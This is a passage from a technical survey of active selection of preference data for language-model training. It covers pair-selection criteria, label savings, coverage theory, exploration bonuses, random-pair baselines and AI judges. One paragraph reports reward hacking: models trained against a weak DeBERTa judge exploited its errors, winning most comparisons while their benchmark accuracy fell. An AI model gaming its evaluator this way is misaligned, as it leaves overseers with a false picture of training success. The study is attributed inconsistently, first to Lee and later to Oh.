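The later *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) uses a larger pool of answers. For each prompt, 30 open-weight models from 12 families each write an answer, so the candidates vary widely in quality. The paper introduces two criteria for finding pairs with large differences in quality. One draws two utility functions and pairs the best answer under the first with the worst under the second. The other picks the pair with the largest gap that is still plausible under the system's estimates. Both rest on the hypothesis that the difference in quality between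 two answers matters more for training than how good either one is. With as little as one-sixth of the labels, the resulting data sets matched or outperformed those from fixed selection rules. A language model again provided the labels.

The largest claimed saving comes from *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026). The system samples sixteen answers to each prompt and asks about the pair that causes the most disagreement among a hundred small networks on top of the reward model. For a question about whether a comment was positive or negative, the least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral." The system updates both the reward model and the language model after every 64 prompts, whereas the 2024 work on double Thompson sampling kept the language model fixed.

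A language model with 9 billion parameters learned as much from fewer than 20,000 labels with this method as from 200,000 with an offline method, which samples all its answers from the starting model. The new method also samples answers from the model as it is updated, and it adds a small positive constant to the training signal to prevent performance from collapsing late in training. A version with these two changes but randomly chosen pairs already did much better than the offline method, so active selection accounts for only part of the tenfold reduction in labels.

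Asghari and colleagues also predict a thousandfold reduction in labels at one million labels if the fitted curves continue. For the offline method, that means extrapolating from 200,000 labels to a billion. The experiment's prompts were close to production scale and came from an internal collection that Google routinely uses for training. However, the labels came from a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human feedback, so the reduction with live annotators remains unknown.

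### Fresh samples and exploration bonuses

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) offers an explanation for why fresh answers help. When all answers come from a fixed model, the error after n comparisons shrinks in proportion to √(C/n), where C is large if the answers cover the best policy poorly. An online learner can reduce C. After a first batch of roughly C comparisons, it can sample better answers, so the next batch covers the best policy better.

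Suppose C is 100 and the developer wants √(C/n) to reach 0.1. With a fixed model, this takes 10,000 comparisons. If the first 100 comparisons improve the model enough to reduce C to 4, another 400 will do. The analysis applies to ordinary on-policy DPO, where each batch comes from the current model with no added incentive to explore.

Fresh sampling relaxes the coverage requirement but doesn't remove it, because the first batch must still contain something to learn from. If the starting model never gives a faith-based answer, C is infinite for a policy that does, and fresh samples from the same model won't help. A language model rarely gives an answer zero probability, but at 1.7%, as in the earlier example, most sets of four answers contain no faith-based one.

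An *exploration bonus*, like the one in RUNE, rewards the model for trying answers whose utility is uncertain. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) explains that applying this idea to preferences is difficult because a comparison reveals only the difference between two utilities. Suppose the utility of answers in verse is uncertain. Giving each answer its own bonus could lead the model to write both in verse, and the annotator's choice then wouldn't show whether people prefer verse to prose. The paper proposes a different way of sampling the two answers and proves a bound on total regret that grows only polynomially with the problem's parameters.

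The coverage analysis suggests that fresh samples alone may be enough if the starting model produces a reasonable range of answers. A bonus or deliberately varied sampling helps more when the model rarely produces answers that some people want.

### When random pairs do as well

Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, tested active selection in online DPO with four models of up to 7 billion parameters. Following Muldrew and colleagues' combined criterion, they first kept the prompts on which the model's answers were least predictable, then selected the pairs with the largest gap in implied utility. They compared this method with random pairs from the same model on harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions.

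Active selection did not consistently improve the win rate, and results were similar when models from the GPT-5 family provided the labels. Each cycle of selection and training took about 20 times as long as with random pairs. Oh and colleagues suggest that answers from a capable current model are already informative, so random pairs provide enough variety and take almost no computation to select.

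Active selection had a clearer benefit for the fragile Gemma-2B model. After harmlessness training with random pairs, its average accuracy on general benchmarks fell by 9.6 percentage points with one judge and 12.4 with another. These averages include some runs in which accuracy collapsed. With active selection, accuracy stayed within half a point of its starting value. The effect was much smaller for the stronger Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B models.

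The negative result doesn't contradict Asghari and colleagues' gains, because Oh and colleagues selected pairs on which one model was confident, whereas Asghari and colleagues selected pairs on which many networks disagreed. Oh and colleagues also used about 10,000 examples per setting, compared with Asghari and colleagues' 200,000 prompts. Although it tested only one active criterion, Oh and colleagues' study is strong evidence against assuming that every such criterion will help.

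### AI judges in place of people

In most of these experiments, the simulated expert is an AI judge. Muldrew and colleagues justify their choice of GPT-4 with earlier research on summaries, in which it agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other. They also had models label the same 50 pairs twice. GPT-4 gave the same answer more than 90% of the time, compared with about 60% for GPT-3.5. This suggests that GPT-4's labels contain little random noise, but they could still be consistently biased, for example toward longer answers.

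A weak judge can make training look successful when it has failed. When Oh and colleagues used a small reward model called DeBERTa as the judge, trained models often won more than 90% of comparisons while their accuracy on general benchmarks fell by more than 10 percentage points. The same judge supplied the labels and measured success, so models that exploited its errors scored higher. When the judge was Skywork, a stronger reward model, win rates were only about 50% to 60%.

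AI judges also have trouble with answers that people disagree about. Jiang and colleagues collected 31,250 human ratings and preferences, with 25 people judging each example. They report that language models, reward models and AI judges matched human ratings less well when annotators' preferences diverged, even though the answers were similar in overall quality. A judge that returns a single verdict can't show when half the annotators want a faith-based answer and half want a secular one.

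Even with human labels, a shared utility estimate gives both answers the same score if annotators split evenly. Once the networks all predict 50:50, the mutual information is zero, and the system stops querying a difference that matters a great deal to both groups. A developer needs to know who gave each label and to have several people judge the same answers. Community Alignment provides both, with at least ten annotators for each of 2,582 prompts.
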